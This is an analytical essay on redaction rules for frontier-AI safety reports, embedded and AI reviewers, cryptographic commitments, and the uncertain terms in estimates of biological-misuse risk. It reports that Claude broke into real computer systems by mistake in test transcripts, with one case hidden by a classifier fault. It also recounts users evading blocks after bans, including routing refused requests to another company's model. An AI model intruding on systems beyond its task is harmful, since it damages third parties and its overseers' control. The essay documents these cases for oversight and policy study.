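California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety documents. Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The published version must describe the nature of each redaction and the justification for it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. The developer must keep the redacted text for five years, but no official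 automatically receives it.

The duty to justify redactions helps readers tell whether a developer removed text for safety or for commercial reasons, which they often cannot do from a short model report. But a developer can withhold a full explanation by saying that it would reveal a trade secret, and readers have no way to challenge this. The duty to keep the unredacted text matters mainly if the state investigates, because the attorney general could then compare what was removed with the reasons given. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities, and these employees may be best placed to notice an improper redaction.

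New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed in June 2025 gave the state's attorney general and homeland security officials the right to see a developer's safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. Amendments then rewrote much of the Act to follow California's law, and the redaction rules in the two laws are now largely the same. The original version would have been better for misuse evidence, because officials could have read the hazardous passages without anyone publishing them.

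The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is closer to the original New York text. Signing it is voluntary and can help companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each relevant model, both unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. The public gets at most a summary, from which the company may remove sensitive commercial information and anything whose publication would make its safeguards less effective. The Code does not require the company to mark or explain what it left out.

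Californians therefore learn more about why material was withheld, while the European regulator sees more of that material. The AI Office is in effect a confidential reviewer that the company did not choose. But the Code does not require it to publish a verdict on each report, so the public may never learn whether it found the evidence convincing. A law could combine the two approaches by giving a regulator the full text, requiring the developer to state the reason for each redaction, and having the regulator report whether it agrees.

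None of these rules was written mainly for outside reviewers' reports. SB 53 requires a developer to justify redactions in documents it publishes to comply with the Act. This duty probably does not cover the passages Anthropic removed from METR's study, because METR, not Anthropic, published the study. The contract between the reviewer and the company largely determines the terms of such a study.

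### Reviewers inside the company

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic could not publish all of its safety evidence, so it wanted evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it did. It said evaluators needed expertise and independence, which included owning no shares in the company. It also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

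*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, adds that METR's six-person team has company hardware, a workspace, and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. According to the report, Anthropic cannot veto the publication of the team's risk analysis. This improves on the terms of METR's October review, though METR's November study shows how much a company can still remove without a veto.

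Reviewers inside a company can follow up a suspicious answer, while those who receive a document can only ask for another one. Having reviewers inside may also lead staff to recheck their work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 test transcripts found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems by mistake. Because of a classifier fault, the search had missed some transcripts, which staff came across in August while assembling material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. The incidents did not involve human misuse, but preparing material for reviewers of misuse research might expose similar faults.

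METR specialises in AI systems, so its staff would need help to judge whether a conversation about a pathogen was dangerous. A biology specialist such as SecureBio would need similar access to check for misuse. Each person with access could leak a hazardous detail, so a company may reasonably give reviewers free access to its monitoring systems but let only one or two reviewers see the most sensitive biological files.

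Independence is harder to protect when reviewers work alongside the people they are assessing. METR refuses payment, which removes one source of pressure. But a reviewer still depends on the company's goodwill if it wants to return next year, or if its reputation rests on having better access than anyone else. A regulator could reduce that dependence by guaranteeing access for a fixed term, whatever the reviewers publish.

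Anthropic has also tried using an AI model as a reviewer, and its August *Risk Report* includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment. The Next Web reports that the model had access to internal messages, documents and code, and produced the review in 24 minutes. The review called the assessment largely faithful, but criticised Anthropic for redacting an informative incident entirely when it could have given a more abstract account. A model can read far more than a person and need not remember hazardous details afterwards. But Anthropic trained the model, chose its instructions and decided what it could see, so the review is better as an internal check than as an attestation.

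### Saying what is missing

Reviewers can use a redaction statement to tell readers whether a company removed anything and whether it mattered. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that no redacted information was important to the report's conclusions, except where the report said so. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato listed in an online comment what the published version left out, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said the redactions had not affected the conclusions.

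The redactions in METR's November study removed evidence that mattered, so METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to remove, but readers can still see which conclusions depend on evidence they can examine and which depend on trusting METR.

For misuse research, a redaction statement could also give the reason for each removal and whether the missing evidence made the reviewer more or less worried. Publishing the reasons is usually harmless, but disclosing that the removed evidence made a model look more dangerous would create an attention hazard. A reviewer could reduce this hazard by giving one overall verdict, such as "higher risk than the public evidence suggests", without linking it to a particular test or pathogen.

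### Proving that a document has not changed

Companies can use cryptography to show that they have not altered a secret document. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters, which serves as its fingerprint. Changing a single comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two documents that share one. The company publishes

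c = H(r, m)

where m is the full document, r is a long random number that the company keeps secret, and H is the hash function. The string c is called a commitment. If the company later gives m and r to a regulator, the regulator can calculate H(r, m) and see whether it matches. Without the random number, an outsider could guess a short secret. If the missing word could only be "yes" or "no", for example, the outsider could calculate the fingerprints of both and see which one the company had published.

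A company can also commit to each passage separately. It pairs up the resulting fingerprints, calculates a fingerprint for each pair, and repeats this until one remains, which is the only one it publishes. To prove that a single passage is genuine, it reveals that passage, its random number and a few other fingerprints. For a document of 1,024 passages, ten other fingerprints are enough, because ten rounds of pairing reduce 1,024 to one. The company could release a redacted paragraph once it was no longer dangerous, and readers could check that nobody had edited it since the company published the fingerprint.

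Commitments would solve some problems in the cases above. The British committee could confirm that a confidential copy was the text METR had written. A developer could commit to its danger thresholds before a test and reveal them afterwards, to show that it hadn't changed them to fit the result. The state could verify that the text a developer kept for five years under SB 53 was the original.

A commitment does not show that the document is true, complete or properly redacted. If Anthropic had committed to its February *Risk Report*, the fingerprint would have confirmed that a copy was unaltered, even though the report overlooked the classifier fault. More elaborate methods can prove that a company calculated a score correctly from secret data, but not that its staff recorded the data honestly or chose a sensible test. A commitment also does not oblige a company to reveal anything later,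 so it needs a release date or an outside body with the power to demand the document.

### Reviewers whom the company chooses

Critics can object that these remedies leave the company in charge, since it often picks the reviewer, sets the terms and can cut the text. A company's veto over the text and its choice of reviewer damage a review in different ways. As a hypothetical example, suppose companies make 100 safety claims, of which 80 are sound. A reviewer endorses 90% of the sound claims and 20% of the unsound ones, which gives 72 correct endorsements and 4 mistaken ones. About 95% of the endorsed claims are then sound.

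If the companies veto every critical review, readers still see the same 76 endorsements, which are still right 95% of the time. But readers lose the warning about the other 24 claims, 16 of which are unsound, and can't tell them apart from claims that nobody reviewed.

An endorsement is weaker evidence when the company chooses the reviewer. If each company can hire three such reviewers, whose mistakes are independent, and publish only a favourable review, about half of the unsound claims will be endorsed, and 89% of endorsed claims will be sound. If the companies instead find one lenient reviewer who endorses every sound claim and 60% of the unsound ones, 87% of endorsed claims will be sound, not much better than the 80% that readers could have assumed without any review.

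Announcing each review before it begins would limit both kinds of damage, because readers would notice if a verdict never appeared. Medical researchers register their trials for a similar reason. Banning vetoes would also help, as would having someone other than the company's managers choose the reviewer. At Anthropic, this could be the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company set up to protect its public mission and which is allowed to request an outside review of the *Risk Reports*. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the trust had not requested one in August and argues that it should next time.

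A developer can also refuse a reviewer. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, September 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing. A company may have good reasons to refuse a particular test, but while testing remains voluntary, the public cannot count on the most demanding reviewer getting access.

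In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra has worked on METR's investigations but writes in a personal capacity. Outside scientists would still have to trust that an investigator was not lying, but they could form their own view on the difficult judgements. They could also assess the investigators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra concedes that METR cannot publish everything. One of its reports described the methods at length but left out the prompts and code.

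Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, where much of the evidence would help rival companies more than attackers. Cotra wants companies to learn about one another's safety work, which is a reason to keep commercial secrecy to a minimum. Some misuse evidence, however, would help attackers directly, and nobody can criticize it openly without creating the hazard. Without a confidential reviewer, that evidence would usually get no outside check, so even an imperfect reviewer is better than none.

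The objection is much stronger for information that would be safe to publish. If a company withholds sample sizes, margins of error or the reasons for its redactions and offers an attestation instead, only a few people can check its work, and a larger group would be much more likely to spot a mistake. Reviewers could refuse to vouch for such details and ask the company to publish them. They could also say which questions they could not answer with the access they had. For example, SecureBio could establish that a model refused certain requests, but it could not have learned from OpenAI's files how many people would try to misuse the model or how often they would succeed.

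## Which numbers in misuse risk estimates stay uncertain

Most terms in the risk equation contain three kinds of uncertainty. Researchers could reduce the first with studies they can publish in full. They could reduce the second only with closed research, because the results are hazardous or belong to an intelligence service. The third would remain even for a government with access to everything, because removing it would mean releasing a pathogen or helping someone attack.

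| Term | Open research can narrow | Only closed research can narrow | No ethical study can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable actors | How many people have the training and money; how AI changes beginners' skill at harmless tasks | How AI changes skill at more realistic tasks; what state programmes can do | How many people could finish a real weapon |
| Chance of an attempt | Public records of past plots | Unpublicised plots; intelligence on states; AI companies' account records | How many more people would try if it became easier |
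| Chance of success | Results on harmless versions of single steps | Part of the gap between harmless and real tasks | The success rate of real attempts |
| Chance that safeguards fail | How often public models refuse | Unfixed weaknesses; how often police detect a plot | How a determined attacker would respond to all the safeguards together |
| Size of the harm | Natural outbreaks; past cyberattacks | Whether existing drugs work against an altered pathogen | How an engineered pathogen would spread and kill |

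The last column mainly concerns biological weapons. For cyberattacks, much of its content belongs in columns further left, because there are practice networks and records of real incidents to draw on.

### Who would try

The number of people with the right background is the least uncertain quantity in the equation. Righetti estimates from official statistics that about 20 million science and engineering graduates worldwide could afford the equipment, with a 90% range of 10 to 40 million.

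How many science graduates would attempt an attack is much less certain. Righetti compared several kinds of evidence. Past plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons suggested about 0.01 attempts a year per million science graduates. A comparison with attempts to assassinate US presidents suggested 0.1. Answers to a forecasting survey ranged from 0.01 to 100, and Righetti thought some were unreasonably high. The model uses 0.03, with a range of 0.003 to 0.3, based on a judgement about which comparison fits best.

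Public records also miss plots that police stopped quietly. Righetti counts about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists felt strongly that the number of people with such intentions was more than ten a year, over 30 times as many. A government could reduce this uncertainty without any experiment by counting its own closed cases and publishing the total without describing any of them. Righetti expects this number to be harder to narrow down than the others, but thinks agencies with private information have more options.

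Even a perfect count of past attempts might predict the future poorly, because terrorism comes in waves. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s.

### What one AI company saw

AI companies can see what people ask their models to do, so they have evidence of attempted misuse that governments may lack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the five cases of possible biological misuse that the company disclosed in September. As far as Anthropic knew, no company had published such evidence before.

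In one case, a platform gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Someone used it to ask for help with a grant application for work that could make a virus more dangerous, to be done at a military research institute. Anthropic's classifier blocked the requests and the company banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on a different virus. The classifiers limited this researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help mainly clerical.

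The other three cases met less resistance. A customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application for virus research in about an hour. Two researchers worked on toxins mostly unhindered because Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new compounds.

Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and the specific agents and techniques, though it named some of the viruses. It said it was not claiming that the scientists intended harm, and that identifying them could endanger them.

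Uncertainty about intent matters more for the risk equation than the missing names do. All five projects might have been aimed at vaccines or medicines, so none of them counts as a confirmed attempt. Anthropic also chose the cases as notable examples, so they are a poor basis for estimating a rate. It came closer to a rate when it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversary states. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and "some with notable dual-use potential". It did not report how many had that potential, how many accounts it searched, or what share of such work the search would catch.

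Those figures would not help anyone build a weapon, and without them even a reassuring result means little. If a company found no attackers in a year, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that it would detect fewer than about three a year on average. If it detects one attacker in ten, there could be as many as about 30 a year.

### What governments know about states

The chance that a state makes an attempt depends on what a few leaders have decided. Most of the evidence is secret intelligence, but Anthropic's cases suggest that companies now hold some evidence too. For example, one researcher asked Claude to keep the identity of a toxin vague in progress reports for a national research programme.

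Secret evidence may not establish a state's intentions either. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. An intelligence service that read their messages might have concluded that the programme was harmless. Closed research can greatly narrow the estimate of intent if it draws on one of the few people who know the real purpose, but otherwise it can mislead.

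### Success, safeguards and harm

Open trials measure success only on harmless tasks, and nobody has measured how well those results transfer to real ones. The trials also can't show how long a real attacker would keep trying. Righetti estimates this from past plots and a survey, using studies of dieting and gym membership as a rough check. Righetti assumes that, of the people willing to spend a month making such a weapon, about a third would spend three months and 8% (range 2% to 30%) would spend a year. If Righetti is right, an AI model that helps only people who persist for a year would add few successful attackers.

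Published refusal rates leave out safeguard faults that a developer has not found or disclosed. A refusal may also fail to stop the user. In Anthropic's first case, the operator arranged for another company's model to answer requests that Claude refused. The chance that safeguards fail therefore depends partly on the most permissive of the capable models an attacker can reach, so no developer can measure it alone.

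Nobody can directly measure the harm an unreleased pathogen would cause. Righetti rates the evidence on deaths as strong because researchers have studied many natural epidemics, but still gives a range of 100,000 to 10 million deaths. The rating depends on the assumption that an engineered epidemic would resemble a natural one. In a scenario where AI also helps attackers identify new viruses, Righetti raises the upper end to 100 million, which widens the range from 100-fold to 1,000-fold.

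### How published models fill the gaps

Some researchers leave the unknown terms blank. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives no values for the number of biological attacks or the harm from each, and develops only the chance of success, on the grounds that it is measurable in principle. This avoids false precision, but nobody can calculate a risk without the missing values.

Some estimates use words instead of numbers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) rates the effects of AI on catastrophic terrorism with the probability scale that British intelligence analysts use. It rates an increase in the success rate of attacks as likely, and gives its ratings for the number of attempts and their severity with less confidence. For one route, in which AI helps attackers coordinate, it calls an increase in all three a "realistic possibility", which on that scale means a chance of 40% to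 just under 50%. These ratings cover any increase, however small, so readers cannot tell whether to expect 10% more attacks or ten times as many.

Righetti puts a number on every term.

| Input | Righetti's rating of the public evidence | Estimate, with 90% range where given | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science graduates with enough money | High | 20 million (10 to 40 million) | Official statistics and judgement |
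| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | Low | About 1% | Judgement, informed by expert surveys |
| Share of those who would try in a year | Low | 0.03 per million (0.003 to 0.3) | Judgement, from past plots and other violence |
| Chance that a release starts an epidemic | Low | 20% (10% to 40%) | Judgement, with some of the reasoning withheld |
| Deaths if it does | High | 2.5 million (0.1 to 10 million) | Studies of natural epidemics |

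The model also includes the share of capable people who would overcome practical obstacles and avoid the police. Righetti rates the evidence for this number as medium.

Righetti explains the chance that a release starts an epidemic in less detail than the other inputs because the details are sensitive, but offers to share more with some decision-makers on request. Forecasters had split into two camps on a question that informs this input, and a few had apparently misunderstood it, so Righetti gave their answers little weight. The top of the published range is only four times the bottom, which seems narrow for a question that divides experts so sharply. The withheld reasoning may justify that range, but most readers can't check it.

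Readers can check the inputs that Righetti published. For instance, the summary table labels one row as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but the model uses it as the share who would get through. They can find that mistake in a few minutes with a calculator.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in spring 2025 and gave their own estimates. Their middle estimates were close to Righetti's, but this is weak confirmation because they had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning first. The experts were much less certain than Righetti. For expected yearly deaths without further help from AI, Righetti's range was 146 to 35,000 (about 240-fold), while the median expert's was 58 to 237,000 (about 4,000-fold).

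Estimates of cyberattack risk show a similar pattern. When Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change one type of attack, the answers varied much more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than for the chance of success. When the researchers had language models play the experts, the simulated estimates were less uncertain than the real ones, especially for more capable AI, but they were not based on any extra evidence.

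### The 2025 expert survey

In a larger survey, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters directly estimated the final risk, defined as the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. They then revised their estimates for thirteen hypothetical AI abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the results.

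The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if an AI model matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. In the second case, it fell to 0.4% if companies also strengthened their safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

Most participants expected no model to match the virologists until after 2030. Williams and colleagues then worked with SecureBio to test OpenAI's o3 and found that it already matched them. The experts would not necessarily have put the risk at 1.5% after that result. Someone who thinks a test is very hard will take a pass as a sign of broad ability, but if a model passes years earlier than expected, that person might reasonably conclude that the test was less meaningful than it seemed.

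The institute's summary shows how uncertain the median is, but a later survey gives a better idea of how much experts disagreed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people about a similar outbreak in 2028, and the median was again 0.3%. But a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005%, or one such outbreak in 20,000 years, and a quarter were at or above 1%, or one a century. They also counted laboratory accidents as human-caused, so the answers are not estimates of misuse alone.

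Sixty-five of the 77 participants answered again after learning the results of the Active Site trial. The median forecast fell to 0.2%, and the answers moved closer together. Parry and colleagues see this as growing consensus, but the participants had also seen one another's forecasts, so some may simply have moved towards the group.

### Secret knowledge and strong opinions

An expert who has seen classified evidence may forecast a high risk without being able to explain why, and an expert who has seen none may give the same forecast just as confidently. Checking such forecasts against events would take too long to be useful. If one expert puts the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.3% and another at 3%, ten years without an epidemic would be only 1.3 times as likely under the first estimate as under the second. It would take about 109 years without one for that ratio to reach 20.

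Researchers can instead score experts on questions that resolve sooner. Parry and colleagues did this with their participants' forecasts of the Active Site results. The median virologist expected 40% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks, the median superforecaster expected 16%, and the actual figure was 5.2%. The virologists' specialist knowledge did not obviously help, though the groups were small and the differences were not statistically significant.

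The most accurate predictors also gave much the same estimates of the overall risk as everyone else. The 15 people who did best on the trial questions gave a median risk of 0.18%, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%. Skill at forecasting a laboratory trial apparently doesn't help people much in estimating how many attackers there are or how far a pathogen would spread, so accuracy on one term of a risk estimate is weak evidence of knowledge about another.

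A government could test more directly whether classified evidence improves forecasts. It could ask forecasters with and without security clearance about matters that will later become public, such as the number of people charged with plotting a biological attack over the next two years. If the classified evidence is informative, those with clearance should do better. Both groups would need similar training and forecasting records for the comparison to be fair.

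For questions that will never have a public answer, the government could record each expert's estimate before and after a classified briefing and publish the average change. If a control group given only public material stayed at 0.3% while the briefed group moved from 0.3% to 1%, outsiders would learn that the secret evidence had persuaded the experts who saw it. The evidence could still be wrong, because a briefing can be one-sided and critics outside the room could not correct it. Announcing a large increase might also create an attention hazard.

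### How much each answer would help

The value of settling one term depends on how uncertain the others are. The following illustration uses invented figures and combines the first two terms of the risk equation into the number of attempts a year. The spread of each term is the standard deviation of its natural logarithm. A spread of 1.0 means about a two-in-three chance that the true value is within a factor of 2.7 of the middle estimate. The spreads are 1.0 for attempts, 0.8 for success, 0.5 for safeguards and 1.5 for harm.

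If the errors are independent, the spread of the whole estimate is

√(1.0² + 0.8² + 0.5² + 1.5²) = 2.03

The top of the 95% range is then about 2,900 times the bottom (e^(3.92 × 2.03)). If the middle estimate were 100 deaths a year, the range would run from about 2 to 5,400.

| What researchers settle completely | Ratio of the top of the 95% range to the bottom |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,900 |
| Safeguards | 2,300 |
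| Success | 1,500 |
| Attempts | 1,000 |
| Attempts, success and safeguards | 360 |
| Harm | 220 |

No trial has come close to determining the success term exactly, and doing so would only halve the ratio. Determining the harm term exactly would reduce the ratio by a factor of about 13, more than determining the other three terms combined. The formula squares each term's spread, so the widest term, harm, dominates. It accounts for 54% of the total inside the square root, compared with 15% for success.

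The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey seem to have reasoned similarly. When asked to imagine a new trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, they raised their median estimate of the outbreak risk only from 0.3% to 0.7%.

If the term with the widest range is also the least safe to publish research on, as harm may be for biological weapons, more open research will not make public estimates precise. A government could narrow its own estimate somewhat through research in closed laboratories. If that research removed half of harm's contribution to the total inside the square root, the government's ratio would fall to about 900 while the public's stayed at 2,900. The government would still face the rest of the uncertainty about harm. It might then choose a policy that looks too strict or too lax from outside, and the public could not tell whether the secret evidence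 justified it. A confidential reviewer could help by publishing the narrower range without the experiments behind it, unless the range itself would reveal too much to attackers.

Open research is much more useful for judging how much a particular AI model raises the risk. If the model doubles the chance of success and changes nothing else, it doubles the expected harm, whether that was 2 deaths a year or 5,400. Because uncertainty about the harm doesn't affect this relative increase, a developer comparing two versions of a model can learn a lot from a good trial. But a legislator deciding whether a doubling justifies an expensive restriction still needs to know the expected harm without the model.

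### Where the illustration fails

Harm may not be the most uncertain term. Righetti gives 100-fold ranges for both the chance that a science graduate would try and the deaths from an epidemic, each equivalent to a spread of about 1.4. If attempts had the same spread as harm in the illustration, 1.5, the ratio would start at about 9,000, and settling either term would reduce it to about 1,000. Counting unpublicised plots would then be as valuable as any laboratory finding about pathogens, and much safer.

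The terms may also be correlated. If an attack is easier than analysts think, more people will probably try it, so an analyst who underestimates success is likely to underestimate attempts as well. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors, the total inside the square root rises by 2 × 0.5 × 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8, and the ratio rises from 2,900 to about 6,100. A trial that settled success would then also reduce the uncertainty about attempts, so it would cut the ratio about fivefold, to about 1,200, instead of halving it as it would without the correlation.

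Righetti thinks such links could have a large effect and be hard to measure. In the model, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if science graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if the share of graduates who would make an attempt rises to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

Correlated errors can also narrow the range. The most harmful pathogens may be the hardest to make, so overestimates of success may tend to go with underestimates of harm. A correlation of −0.5 between those two errors, with the other errors independent, would cut the ratio from 2,900 to about 830.

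The formula can also produce probabilities above 100%. If the middle estimate for the chance that safeguards fail is 50%, a spread of 0.5 puts the upper end of the range at 133%. Righetti avoids this by using a different kind of distribution for probabilities. The 100% limit may also help explain why Murray and colleagues' experts disagreed less about probabilities than about numbers of attackers or amounts of damage.

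A range also doesn't show how much the average depends on extreme cases. With the invented spreads and a middle estimate of 100 deaths a year, the average is about 790, because a small chance of an enormous catastrophe adds more to it than the many milder possibilities do. If researchers established that harm was exactly at its middle value, the average would fall to about 260, while the middle estimate would stay at 100. A government that uses the average will therefore take a poorly understood danger more seriously than a well understood one with the same middle estimate. The size of that difference depends on the high end of the harm distribution, where there is the least evidence.

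Finally, the equation covers only the attacks that someone has thought to include. Righetti modelled individuals and groups of up to five people trying to start an epidemic. The experts' 4,000-fold range therefore leaves out attacks by states or larger groups, and attacks with any other kind of weapon.
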